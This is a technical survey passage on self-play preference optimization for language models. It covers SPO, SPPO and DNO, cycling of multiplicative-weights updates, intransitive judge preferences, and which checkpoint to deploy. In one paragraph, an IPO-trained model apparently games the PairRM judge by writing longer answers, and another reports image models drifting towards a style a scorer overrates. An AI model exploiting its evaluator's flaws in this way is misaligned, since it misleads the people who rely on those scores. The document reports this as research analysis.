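SPPO and DNO turn the exponential-weights update into a regression on log-ratios. SPO has no training loss of its own. It uses the win rate of each sampled behaviour as a reward and leaves the optimization to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. (SPO and SPPO both abbreviate "self-play preference optimization", a name that two groups chose independently.)

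### What "minimaximalist" means

Swamy and colleagues call their approach "minimaximalist". They consider it minimalist because it trains neither a reward model nor a second, adversarial policy, and maximalist because it is meant to handle intransitive preferences, noisy preferences, preferences that depend on a whole sequence of actions, and compounding errors. The word also includes "minimax", from the Minimax Winner, their name for the equilibrium.

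They contrast this goal with the *Copeland Winner*, the option with the best average result against the others. In one of their examples, *a* beats *b* 70% of the time, *b* always beats *c*, and *c* always beats *a*. The Copeland Winner is *b*, and a reward model fitted to these comparisons would also score *b* highest. But a policy that always chooses *b* loses to *a* 70% of the time. The Minimax Winner chooses *a* and *b* with probability 5/12 each and *c* with probability 1/6, and no option beats it more than half the time.

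Compounding errors are a separate problem for methods that learn from a fixed dataset. Suppose a model completes the sentence "The … orbits around the …", and the data contain a single comparison, in which "Moon, Earth" beats "Moon, Sun". The model usually fills the first blank with "Moon" but occasionally writes "Earth". After "Earth", one version of the model continues with "Sun" and another with "Earth". Both versions give the same probabilities to the two sentences in the data, so they have the same DPO loss, even though the second sometimes writes "The Earth orbits around the Earth". A judge who sees fresh samples from the model would notice the mistake. SPO always trains on fresh samples, as does DPO when it runs in rounds.

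### Any no-regret learner will do

The theory behind SPO is a *reduction*, which means that it turns the problem of finding an equilibrium into one that other algorithms already solve. Take any no-regret learner and, in round $t$, reward each behaviour with its win rate against the learner's own current policy $\pi_t$. If the learner's largest regret after $T$ rounds is $R_T$, the regret argument given earlier bounds the duality gap of the average policy:

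$$\text{gap}(\bar\pi_T) \le \frac{2R_T}{T}.$$

The average policy therefore approaches equilibrium at whatever rate the learner's own regret bound provides.

Swamy and colleagues also describe the win rate as a reward model that changes with the policy. Standard RLHF fits a reward model once and then maximizes its score, whereas in SPO the score of a behaviour falls as soon as the policy learns to beat it. They conjecture that standard RLHF or DPO could also reach the Minimax Winner on average if it collected fresh comparisons and refitted its reward model often enough.

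The reduction assumes that the class of policies is convex, so any mixture of policies is itself a policy in the class. The SPO paper concludes from this that nobody ever needs to store a distribution over policies, "either in theory or practice". This is too optimistic for neural networks, because a network of fixed size may not be able to reproduce a mixture of its earlier versions, and training does not require it to.

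### Decisions with many steps

A robot makes a long series of decisions, and a judge compares whole *trajectories*, the complete records of what the robot encountered and did. The number of possible trajectories is far too large for a separate weight on each. SPO's theoretical algorithm therefore runs exponential weights separately at every decision point. Let $\phi$ be the history up to step $h$, and let $Q_t^h(\phi, a)$ be the average win rate of trajectories that begin with $\phi$, take action $a$ and then follow $\pi_t$. The *advantage* $A_t^h(\phi,a)$ is this value minus its average over the actions that $\pi_t$ would take at that point. The update is

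$$\pi_{t+1}^h(a \mid \phi) \propto \pi_t^h(a \mid \phi)\,\exp\big(\eta\,A_t^h(\phi, a)\big).$$

Good learning at each history adds up to good learning overall, even though a change at an early step alters which later histories occur. This follows from the performance difference lemma, due to Sham Kakade and John Langford, which expresses the total regret against a comparator as a sum of the regrets at the individual steps, weighted by how often the comparator reaches each history. These weights do not depend on the learner, so they stay the same in every round, and a small regret at each history implies a small total. The factor of $H$ in SPO's bound comes from the sum over steps.

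The policy has to condition on the full history because the judge's preference can depend on all of it. A policy that sees only the robot's current state cannot distinguish between different histories that end in that state. The algorithm must also update the policy at every history in every round, which is impossible for any realistic task.

When a complete response counts as a single action, as for language models, $H = 1$ and the rule is the familiar exponential-weights update. Treating each token as a step gives nearly the same result. The advantages along a response $y$ then telescope, because the value after one token is the starting value for the next:

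$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_t^h = P(y \succ \pi_t) - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Multiplying the token probabilities therefore gives the same exponential factor as the update for whole responses. The only difference is in the normalizing constants, since the token version has one for every prefix of the response. Their logarithms are of order $\eta^2$, so the two updates agree for small step sizes. (This comparison is a calculation, not a result in the SPO paper.)

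### The practical algorithm

The version that Swamy and colleagues run keeps a queue of $B$ recent trajectories, which the starting policy fills at first. In each round, the current policy generates one new trajectory $\xi_t$, and the judge compares it with everything in the queue. The reward is the average result,

$$r_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} P(\xi_t \succ \xi_b),$$

up to the change of scale noted earlier. The algorithm divides this reward equally among the $H$ steps of the trajectory, passes it to a reinforcement learning method and puts the new trajectory in the queue in place of the oldest one. At the end, it returns the best of all the iterates on validation data.

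Splitting the reward equally gives a stumble as much credit as the recovery that follows it, but the shares still add up to the original reward, so the best policies stay the same. Swamy and colleagues found that the split made learning much faster.

The optimizer is PPO for discrete choices and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) for continuous control. SAC trains one network, the critic, to predict future reward and another, the actor, to choose actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for randomness. It learns from a *replay buffer* of past experience. The settings differ between experiments:

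| Experiment | Optimizer | Queue size $B$ | Replay buffer (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic choice among three options | PPO | 1,000 | none |
| Higher total reward preferred, with or without noise | SAC | 100 | 100,000 |
| Reward limited in the last quarter | SAC | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Simulated ant with cyclic preferences | SAC | 10 or 100 | 1,000,000 |

The paper gives both values for the ant in neighbouring parts of the appendix. Its main text describes 10 to 100 as typical, but the three-option experiment uses 1,000.

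### How far this is from the theorem

The reduction assumes that the opponent is the current policy, and the queue contains older ones. Rerunning the argument with a lagging opponent (again a calculation) adds one term to the bound on an opponent's edge:

$$\text{edge} \le \frac{R_T}{T} + \text{the policy's average edge over its own queue}.$$

The left side is the edge over the average opponent in the queue, which over a long run is almost the same as the average policy. The extra term is the average training reward minus 1/2, so it is easy to measure. It is small if the policy changes slowly, but it may not shrink with more rounds if the policy keeps finding ways to beat its recent versions.

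The lag is considerable with the published SAC settings, which imply about one gradient step per simulated time step. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, as is usual in these simulators, a queue of 100 trajectories spans about 100,000 gradient steps.

The replay buffer adds a second delay. Each trajectory keeps the reward it received when it was new, and a buffer of a million steps holds about 1,000 episodes, so the actor may learn from wins over opponents that left the queue long ago. Swamy and colleagues shortened the buffer to 100,000 steps in the experiments with a queue of 100 because they worried about stale preferences. Stale rewards are harmful in a cyclic game because a policy that has already moved from rock to paper still gets rewarded for beating rock, so it goes further towards paper than it should.

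Replacing the exponential-weights update with PPO or SAC involves several approximations. For certain kinds of policy, this update is identical to the *natural policy gradient*, a form of gradient ascent that measures distance by changes in the policy's behaviour rather than in its weights. Researchers designed PPO to approximate the natural gradient with less computation. It reuses each batch of samples for several steps and clips the objective so that moving a probability too far in one round brings no further gain. Swamy and colleagues consider PPO and SAC reasonable approximations, but they prove no regret bound for either with a neural network.

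SAC is the further of the two from Hedge. Under exponential weights, the logarithm of a response's probability contains the sum of all its past win rates. The target of SAC's actor is proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the critic's current estimate and $\alpha$ is the weight of the randomness bonus. The old policy does not appear in this formula, so earlier opponents affect the update only to the extent that the replay buffer preserves them. This is closer to fictitious play against a window of recent opponents than to Hedge. Both updates are called soft policy iteration, so the difference is easy to miss.

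The guarantee also does not cover the single iterate that the practical algorithm returns. The best iterate on validation data is well defined when there is a true reward to measure, but when preferences are cyclic, it depends on which opponents the iterates are compared against.

### Experiments with cyclic preferences

All the experiments compare SPO with a reward model (RM) that Swamy and colleagues keep retraining on new comparisons while the policy learns. This baseline is stronger than standard RLHF, which usually fits the reward model once. Freezing the reward model partway through training consistently made the baseline's results worse.

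The simplest test has three options and three groups of raters. A fraction $a$ of the raters prefers option 2 to option 3, a fraction $b$ prefers 3 to 1, and a fraction $c$ prefers 1 to 2. Each group is indifferent to the remaining option. Together, these preferences form a cycle. The Minimax Winner chooses options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, so each option's probability equals the fraction of raters who are indifferent to it.

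SPO matched these probabilities almost exactly for a range of group sizes, while RM ended up choosing one option nearly all the time. RM failed partly because it was hard to tune. When Swamy and colleagues retrained the reward model more often, which in theory should have brought it closer to SPO, learning became unstable.

This is the only experiment in which they could compute the equilibrium and compare it with the result. They compared it with the average choice over the whole run of 50 million steps. For a single decision, this is the behaviour of the average policy, which is what the theorem describes, so the test supports the theorem. But the average would look the same whether the policy had settled at the equilibrium early on or kept circling it until the end.

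The second cyclic test uses Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a plane. The preference between two trajectories depends 70% on the angle at which they end and 30% on their final distance from the centre. On angle, a trajectory loses to one that finishes up to 45 degrees ahead of it around the circle, and on distance, finishing further out is better, up to a radius of 10. Swamy and colleagues could not compute the Minimax Winner here, but by symmetry it should be a policy that walks at least that far in a direction chosen uniformly at random.

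The SPO paper plots the robot's final position every 100,000 training steps, and the positions repeatedly trace a circle of the right radius. The paper describes this as matching the Minimax Winner on average, which is fair. But a policy at the equilibrium would pick a new direction at random in every episode, so successive points would jump around the circle. In the plots, the angle changes steadily, so each policy probably walks in roughly one direction, which training keeps turning to beat recent samples.

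A single policy from this run would be easy to exploit. An opponent that knew its current direction could walk slightly ahead of it and win the angular part of the comparison every time. The run lasted tens of millions of steps, and the plots show no sign of the rotation dying out. Swamy and colleagues ran ten random seeds and report the same trend in all of them.

The settings help to explain the rotation. For this test, $\alpha$ was fixed at $10^{-4}$ to keep the policy random. If the reward was split over 1,000 steps, as in the pseudo-code, and later rewards were discounted as is usual in SAC, the critic's values could reach about 0.1. Dividing these values by $\alpha$ would give exponents as large as 1,000, so the randomness bonus may have done little to stop the actor from moving to a near-best response.

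The printed code for this preference also breaks a condition of the theorem. When two trajectories both end more than 10 units out, each gets the full score for distance regardless of their order in the comparison, so the results for the two orders do not add up to one. This probably makes little difference once every trajectory goes that far. The listing also uses a variable it never defines, so the code that ran must have been slightly different.

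### Experiments with a true score

The remaining experiments use standard control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which the simulator awards points at every step. A hidden score ranks the trajectories, so the preferences have no cycles. These experiments therefore test whether SPO is a practical way to learn from comparisons, but not whether it finds equilibria in games that need a mixture.

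| Preference | Result for SPO compared with RM |
|---|---|
| The trajectory with more points wins | Learns as fast or faster |
| The same, with some verdicts flipped at random | Similar on some tasks, noticeably worse on others |
| More points win, if the last quarter stays below a limit | Consistently passes a threshold that RM often fails to reach |

The first setting should favour RM, because the score is a sum of rewards for individual steps, which is what its reward model can represent. SPO still did about as well and used fewer comparisons, about 1 million against 2.5 million. Collecting either number from human raters would be too expensive. For slower judges, Swamy and colleagues suggest freezing the policy and collecting comparisons in batches, which preserves the no-regret property as long as the batches grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

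With noisy verdicts, the evidence for SPO is weaker than the paper's opening pages suggest. A caption there claims that SPO learns more reliably than RM under noise, but the results in the table are mixed, as Swamy and colleagues report when they discuss the experiment. Their explanation is convincing. A reward model pools comparisons from many trajectories and averages out the errors, whereas SPO labels each trajectory from its own $B$ comparisons. If 20% of verdicts are wrong, a true difference of 0.1 in win rate shrinks to 0.06, and random flips add noise of about 0.04 to each label with $B = 100$, or 0.13 with $B = 10$. Swamy and colleagues propose learning a preference model to average out the noise without returning to a single score, but they did not try it.

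In the last setting, the agent should collect as many points as it can in the first three quarters of an episode, then earn no more than $r_{\max}$ in the last quarter. An agent that keeps a constant pace can therefore earn at most $4r_{\max}$ in total. SPO consistently exceeded this, so it had learned to change its behaviour partway through. The comparison with RM is less informative than it looks, because RM's reward model scores each step from the current state and action and so cannot directly represent a limit on one part of the episode. A reward model that scored whole trajectories could represent it, since the preference still follows a score.

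### Win-rate rewards for language models

Swamy and colleagues did not test SPO on language models, but their appendix gives a version for prompts. It drops the queue because old responses to other prompts are useless as opponents. The policy instead samples $k \ge 2$ responses to the same prompt, and each response's reward is its average result against the other $k-1$. Unlike SPPO's estimate, this average leaves out the response's tie with itself. This method needs at least two generations per prompt, whereas a reward model could score a single response.

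The appendix also lists later methods as instances of the reduction with different optimizers. One is DNO, which uses online DPO. Another is *REBEL* (Gao et al., 2024), whose regression on differences was mentioned earlier with DNO. Gao et al. report strong results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and describe the method as similar to or better than PPO and DPO overall while using less computation. None of this tests the queue or the SAC variant.

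*Pref-GRPO* (2025) combines the same kind of reward with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It uses win rates within the group to train text-to-image models. One experiment converted an ordinary image-scoring model's scores into win rates. Training on the raw scores made the images drift towards a dark style that the scoring model overrated, and training on the win rates substantially reduced this drift. Scores cannot form a cycle, so the benefit did not come from handling intransitive preferences. The conversion probably helped because a win rate ignores the size of a score difference, which leaves less to gain from pushing one response's score ever higher.

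Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, analysed rewards that depend on the other responses in a group. Subtracting the group's average from such rewards usually changes the objective, severely so for diversity bonuses. Pure win rates are an exception, because their average within a group is always exactly 1/2 and so acts as a constant baseline. GRPO then follows the gradient of the win rate against the current policy, as SPO intends. If the reward also includes an ordinary quality score, GRPO gives the win rate $K/(K-1)$ times its intended weight relative to that score, which is double for groups of $K = 2$ and 14% too much for $K = 8$.

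Because the group's average reward is constant, training also has no overall objective to increase. Gao and colleagues show that the win-rate part of the update is a *rotational field*, meaning it is not the gradient of any function. Their experiments use rewards for diversity and for matching a target distribution, so they do not measure how strong the rotation is with real preference data.

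## Why the latest policy can cycle while the average converges

Rotation is a property of the preference game itself, so it remains even when every round applies the exponential-weights update exactly, with the true win rates and a model that reaches its target. The only choice left in that case is whether to keep the latest policy or the average at the end.

### Twenty-five rounds of rock, paper, scissors

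Suppose the first policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let $\eta = 1$. The win rates against this policy are 0.45 for rock, 0.65 for paper and 0.40 for scissors. The update moves the policy to (0.473, 0.347, 0.180). Paper gains probability, as in the earlier example, but the KL divergence of the policy from the equilibrium, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t)$, rises from 0.0702 to 0.0754.

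The next table continues the calculation. The edge is the best opponent's win rate minus 1/2, and the average in each row covers all policies up to that round.

| Round | Latest policy (rock, paper, scissors) | KL from equilibrium | Edge against latest | Average policy | Edge against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.150 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.473, 0.347, 0.180 | 0.075 | 0.147 | 0.487, 0.323, 0.190 | 0.148 |
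| 5 | 0.329, 0.502, 0.169 | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.424, 0.400, 0.176 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 0.141, 0.509, 0.350 | 0.129 | 0.184 | 0.312, 0.472, 0.216 | 0.080 |
| 15 | 0.170, 0.204, 0.626 | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.255, 0.424, 0.322 | 0.084 |
| 20 | 0.490, 0.088, 0.422 | 0.236 | 0.167 | 0.275, 0.347, 0.378 | 0.036 |
| 25 | 0.694, 0.194, 0.111 | 0.301 | 0.292 | 0.352, 0.303, 0.345 | 0.021 |

The probability of playing paper peaks in round 8, scissors in round 16 and rock in round 24, with each peak a little higher than the one before. By round 25 the policy has almost completed one cycle. It again plays rock most often, then paper, then scissors, but its preferences are stronger than at the start. An opponent who always plays paper now beats it 79% of the time, while the best opponent against the average policy wins only 52% of the time.

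The KL divergence grows in every round, but the edge does not, and in round 5 the latest policy is harder to exploit than the first one was. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) gives the inequality behind this: a small KL divergence guarantees a small duality gap, but not the reverse. A drop in the duality gap from one checkpoint to a later one is therefore weak evidence that training is converging.

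### Why the distance never falls

The regret proof tracked the KL divergence from an arbitrary comparator. Taking the equilibrium $\pi^*$ as the comparator gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) = \log Z_t - \eta\,P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t).$$

Suppose that $\pi^*$ has *full support*, meaning that it gives every response a positive probability. No response beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time, yet the average win rate of its own responses against it is exactly 1/2. Every response must therefore win exactly half the time against $\pi^*$, and so must every policy. The change in distance becomes

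$$\log Z_t - \frac{\eta}{2} \;\ge\; 0,$$

where the inequality is the one from Jensen that already appeared with SPPO. It is strict unless all responses have the same win rate against $\pi_t$, which happens only when $\pi_t$ is itself an equilibrium. In the first round of the example, $\log Z$ is 0.5051 and the distance grows by 0.0051.

This is also the error in SPPO's constant. The SPPO targets $\eta\big(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$ average to zero over responses drawn from $\pi^*$, so a policy that matched them would stay at the same distance from equilibrium. But the resulting probabilities sum to more than one. Normalizing them lowers every log-probability by $\log Z_t - \eta/2$, which increases the distance by the same amount.

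A smaller step size $\eta$ slows the policy's drift away from the equilibrium more than it slows its rotation around it. Close to the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors, the policy takes about $22/\eta$ rounds to complete a turn, and its KL divergence from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2/12$ per round. At $\eta = 0.1$, a turn takes about 218 rounds and increases the divergence by 20%. At $\eta = 1$, a turn that starts near the equilibrium multiplies the divergence by about six.

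### Why the average still converges

Adding up the log-ratio equations of the first $T$ rounds connects the two columns of edges in the table:

$$P(y \succ \bar\pi_T) - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{\eta T}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{T+1}(y)}{\pi_1(y)} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\log Z_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)\right].$$

The edge of a response against the average depends on how far the latest policy has moved since the start, divided by $\eta T$. If the policy went round a fixed loop, that distance would stay bounded, so the first term's contribution to the edge would shrink like $1/T$. The second term in the brackets is the total outward drift, which Hoeffding's lemma limits to $\eta^2/8$ per round, so it adds at most $\eta/8$ to the edge. This is the overshooting term in the average-policy theorem.

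With the theorem's step size, $\eta = \sqrt{8\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_1)/T}$, the formula gives a total drift of at most $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_1)$ over $T$ rounds. The latest policy's distance from a full-support equilibrium can therefore at most double, but it never falls below its starting value. Running more rounds with a correspondingly smaller step improves the guarantee for the average but brings the latest policy no closer in KL divergence.

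Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that the strategies players actually use may cycle or even behave chaotically while their average converges.

### The theorems on divergence and cycling

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that play moves away from equilibrium when both players use the update. If the game has a full-support equilibrium, the KL divergence from it never decreases, and play moves towards the boundary, where some probabilities are zero. If no equilibrium has full support, play approaches the smallest set of strategies that contains all the equilibria, but still moves away from equilibrium within that set. The result also holds when the players use different step sizes or slowly reduce them. They contrast this result with the common description of such dynamics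 as "converging to equilibrium".

Cheung (2018) independently proved the divergence in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*. For any positive threshold, at least one response's probability is below it in every round from some point on. The theorem requires a full-support equilibrium, a starting policy that gives every response a positive probability but is not an equilibrium, and a step size that corresponds to $\eta \le 1/2$ for win rates between 0 and 1.

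The main idea also works for $\eta = 1$ when the equilibrium is unique. In any region away from both the equilibrium and the boundary, the increase in KL divergence each round has a positive minimum, so the policy must leave the region after finitely many rounds. Since it cannot get closer to the equilibrium, it must move toward the boundary.

Cheung shows that if the unique equilibrium has full support and the step is small enough, at least two probabilities fall below every threshold infinitely often but also recover to a fixed level infinitely often, so the policy does not settle at the boundary. For rock, paper, scissors, the published condition works out to $\eta < 0.095$ and the recovery level to about 0.048. The recovery depends on exact arithmetic. A language model trained on five samples per prompt will almost never generate a response whose probability has fallen to $10^{-9}$, so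 its training data will lack direct evidence that this response would now win.

Lazarsfeld et al. give a rate for the divergence in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026). In a class of games that includes two-player zero-sum games with a full-support equilibrium, the distance from equilibrium grows geometrically as long as play stays within any fixed distance of it. The factor $1 + \eta^2/12$ is an example of this growth.

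*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) shows that, with a fixed learning rate, the strategies still diverge from the equilibria when each player draws one strategy per round and updates on the payoffs against the opponent's draw.

In continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps, the drift disappears and only the cycle remains. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies two-player zero-sum games in which both players follow the continuous version of the update or of several related rules. If the game has a full-support equilibrium, play from almost every starting point is *recurrent*, meaning that it returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it began. Otherwise, play converges to the set of strategies that use only the responses in the equilibrium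 with the largest support. When the only equilibrium is a single response, play therefore converges to it.

The recurrence theorem covers almost every starting point, but it leaves open the case where both players start from identical policies, as in self-play. For rock, paper, scissors, recurrence can still be shown directly. Because the KL divergence from the uniform policy is constant, the product of the three probabilities is also constant. The policy therefore stays on a closed curve around the equilibrium, and it keeps moving because the curve contains no equilibrium.

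The cycling and drift in these theorems affect only responses that have positive probability at the equilibrium. Gibberish has zero probability there, so a language model trained with exact updates in many small steps would still learn to avoid it.

### Very large steps

The SPPO experiments set $\eta$ to 1000. Applying the update repeatedly gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\,\exp\Big(\eta \sum_{s=1}^{t} P(y \succ \pi_s)\Big),$$

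so the policy depends on each response's cumulative win rate. With $\eta = 1000$, a lead of only 0.05 in this total makes a response $e^{50}$ times more likely relative to its rival. The exact update therefore plays the response with the best record so far practically every time, which is close to fictitious play.

From the same starting policy as before, it plays paper in round 2, scissors in rounds 3 and 4, rock in rounds 5 to 7, paper in rounds 8 to 11, scissors in rounds 12 to 16 and rock in rounds 17 to 22. Each run is one round longer than the last. After three updates, the number in SPPO's training, the policy plays scissors and loses to rock practically every time.

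In this example, the runs grow slowly compared with the total number of rounds, and the edge against the average at the end of each run shrinks like $0.24/\sqrt{T}$, even though the regret bound is vacuous at this step size. Cheung notes that earlier analyses leave it unclear whether the average always converges with a fixed step size. The example describes only the exact update, not the trained SPPO models.

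### When one response beats every other

The latest policy does converge when there is a response $y^*$ that beats every other response with probability at least $1/2 + \Delta$, called a *Condorcet winner* in social choice theory. The equilibrium then always plays $y^*$, so it does not have full support, and the win rate of $y^*$ against $\pi_t$ exceeds 1/2 until the policy reaches $y^*$.

Let $q_t = 1 - \pi_t(y^*)$ be the probability that the policy writes anything else. The distance from equilibrium is now $-\log \pi_t(y^*)$. The win rate of $y^*$ is at least $1/2 + \Delta q_t$, because it ties with itself and beats the rest. The steps can still overshoot, but $y^*$ itself contributes nothing to the overshoot, which is therefore at most $\eta^2 q_t$ for $\eta \le 1$. Together,

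$$-\log \pi_{t+1}(y^*) + \log \pi_t(y^*) \;\le\; -\eta\,(\Delta - \eta)\,q_t.$$

The calculation uses $\log z \le z - 1$ and $e^u \le 1 + u + u^2$ for $u \le 1$. If $\eta < \Delta$, the probability of $y^*$ rises in every round. The total decrease in distance cannot exceed the starting distance, so the sum of the $q_t$ is finite and $q_t$ goes to zero. Once $y^*$ has nearly all the probability, the ratio of each alternative's probability to that of $y^*$ is multiplied by about $e^{-\eta\Delta}$ or less in each round.

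Convergence may still be slow. With $\eta = \Delta/2$, the argument guarantees that $y^*$ has at least half the probability after $8\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_1)/\Delta^2$ rounds. If the margin $\Delta$ is 0.1 and $y^*$ starts with probability $e^{-50}$, this bound is 40,000 rounds. A larger step may also work, but the argument does not cover it.

Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, analyses agents that update on one another's policies; self-play is the single-agent case. If one response beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), a policy that starts within an explicit neighbourhood of always writing that response converges to it. If every comparison has a strict favourite but no response beats all the others, each policy that always writes the same response repels nearby policies. In self-play, this happens because, near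 a policy that always writes $y$, any response that beats $y$ becomes more likely relative to $y$ in every round.

Whether the latest policy converges depends largely on whether a Condorcet winner exists. The Bradley-Terry model guarantees one as long as a single response has the highest score. One can also exist when some preferences form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them, with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. The paper also proves that, without ties, an equilibrium that always plays one response exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and that no other equilibrium then exists.

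### How often is there no such response?

Liu and colleagues also prove that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. They assume that at least three labelers each rank all $n$ responses independently and at random. The rankings are either uniformly random or follow the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight within fixed bounds. Under this model, a labeler fills the ranking from the top, choosing each response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight.

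Under these assumptions, the probability of at least one cycle in the majority preferences approaches 1 exponentially fast in $n$. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for three labelers and close to $1/n$ for a large panel, up to logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, a score will fail to represent human preferences, and that an equilibrium policy will usually mix several responses.

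This conclusion depends heavily on the small panel. Under the Luce model, a random labeler prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\lambda_y/(\lambda_y + \lambda_{y'})$, where $\lambda$ denotes the weights, which is a Bradley-Terry preference with score $\log \lambda$. A preference function that averages over the whole population would therefore contain no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because a few labelers are a noisy sample of the population, while the number of nearly equal responses grows without limit. The conclusion also depends on the bounds on the weights, which exclude responses that are arbitrarily worse than the best.

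The same work includes a simulation with three responses, in which randomly drawn population shares for the six possible rankings produce a cycle about 6% of the time. With three responses and no ties, there is always either a cycle or a winner, so a winner exists in the other 94% of cases. These figures are for random mixtures of opinions, and real populations may have more cycles or fewer.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured intransitivity in model judges. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each compared three models' answers to every AlpacaEval prompt, judging each pair in both orders. The table shows the percentage of prompts with intransitive verdicts.

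| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 3.98 | 21.37 |
| One clearly better, two similar | 5.96 | 22.48 |
| Two similar, one clearly worse | 3.98 | 22.86 |
| All three similar | 8.45 | 20.87 |

A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's results are close to chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell the answers apart and relied on biases, such as a preference for one position in the prompt. Position bias explains only some of the cycles. *ELSPR* (2025), which filters intransitive judgments out of training data, reports that changing the judge's prompt helped only a little in earlier work.

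The cycles mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues compared 20 models by their average results over all the prompts, and GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts then contained none. Self-play training does not get the full benefit of this averaging, because each prompt is a separate game. It also compares answers from a single model, which are likely to be similar in quality, so the last row of the table is probably the most relevant. The share of prompts without a Condorcet winner can differ from the 8% of triples that contain a cycle. It can be lower because some cycles are among answers that all lose to a better one, or higher because a larger set of answers has more chances of a cycle at the top.

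The evidence these papers cite for cycles in human preferences is older and doesn't involve answers from a language model. Liu and colleagues cite work by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard from 2001 for cycles in real data, and *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* cites experiments by Kenneth May from 1954.

The strength of the preferences in a cycle matters as much as how often cycles occur. If all the good responses to a prompt beat one another with probabilities between 0.46 and 0.54, a policy that uses only those responses can have an edge of at most 0.04 over another that does the same. The latest policy may therefore cycle forever and lose at most four percentage points of win rate to such an opponent. In the pooled preferences of the three groups of raters, where each response beats the next with probability 2/3, the largest possible edge is about 0.17.

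## Why a single late checkpoint is used instead of the average

When preferences form cycles, the convergence theorem's guarantee applies only to the average policy, not to any single iterate. Groups that train these models still test and publish single iterates, usually the latest.

### What each project returns

| Work | Theoretical result is about | Practical algorithm returns | Results describe |
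|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Uniform mixture | Not specified | Every round, with the headline from the third of three |
| Rosset and colleagues | Uniform mixture | Best iterate on validation data | Every round of the largest run, with the headline from the sixth of six |
| Swamy and colleagues | Mixture over whole trajectories | Best iterate on validation data | The policy over the course of training |

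The SPPO pseudo-code is a loop without a return statement. In the experiments, each round after the first starts from the model at the end of the previous round's first epoch. The weights after each round are public. Tsai and colleagues also evaluate each round's checkpoint separately. They looked for a public implementation of the practical version of DNO and found none.

Wu and colleagues chose hyperparameters by the average win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, with PairRM as the judge. This test can detect whether a model has merely memorized its training prompts, but not whether it has learned to exploit PairRM's errors, because PairRM also supplied the training signal.

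One of the SPPO paper's baselines shows that selecting a checkpoint by PairRM's preference can be misleading. Wu and colleagues also trained the Mistral model with IPO (identity preference optimization), which applies a squared error to the difference between two log-ratios. PairRM preferred the third IPO model to the third SPPO model. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, the IPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 20.06%, against 28.53% for SPPO. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long answers, since its answers averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's 2,163. PairRM also preferred each new IPO model to the one before, so it would have selected the third, even though the length-controlled score fell every round and was highest for the first.

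### What it would take to use the average

Only Rosset and colleagues explicitly reject the mixture, calling its deployment "unrealistic" without elaborating. They rely instead on the fact that each exact update beats its predecessor and that developers usually have validation data for picking the best iterate. Swamy and colleagues argue that a single policy can always replace a mixture, which is true only if the class of policies is convex. The SPPO paper gives no reason for using a single checkpoint.

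The server can run the mixture simply by picking one checkpoint at random for each prompt and using it to write the whole response. Each response takes as much computation as it would with a single checkpoint, although splitting the traffic makes batches smaller when there are few users.

Storing every policy is easy after three rounds, because there are only four, including the starting model. At 16 bits per weight, each Mistral checkpoint takes about 14.5 gigabytes, so all four fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Tsai and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which are smaller still. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a rank-16 adapter has about 42 million weights even if it covers every linear layer. Storage would matter more at 10,000 rounds, which the theorem may need for a useful guarantee, because that many full checkpoints would take 145 terabytes.

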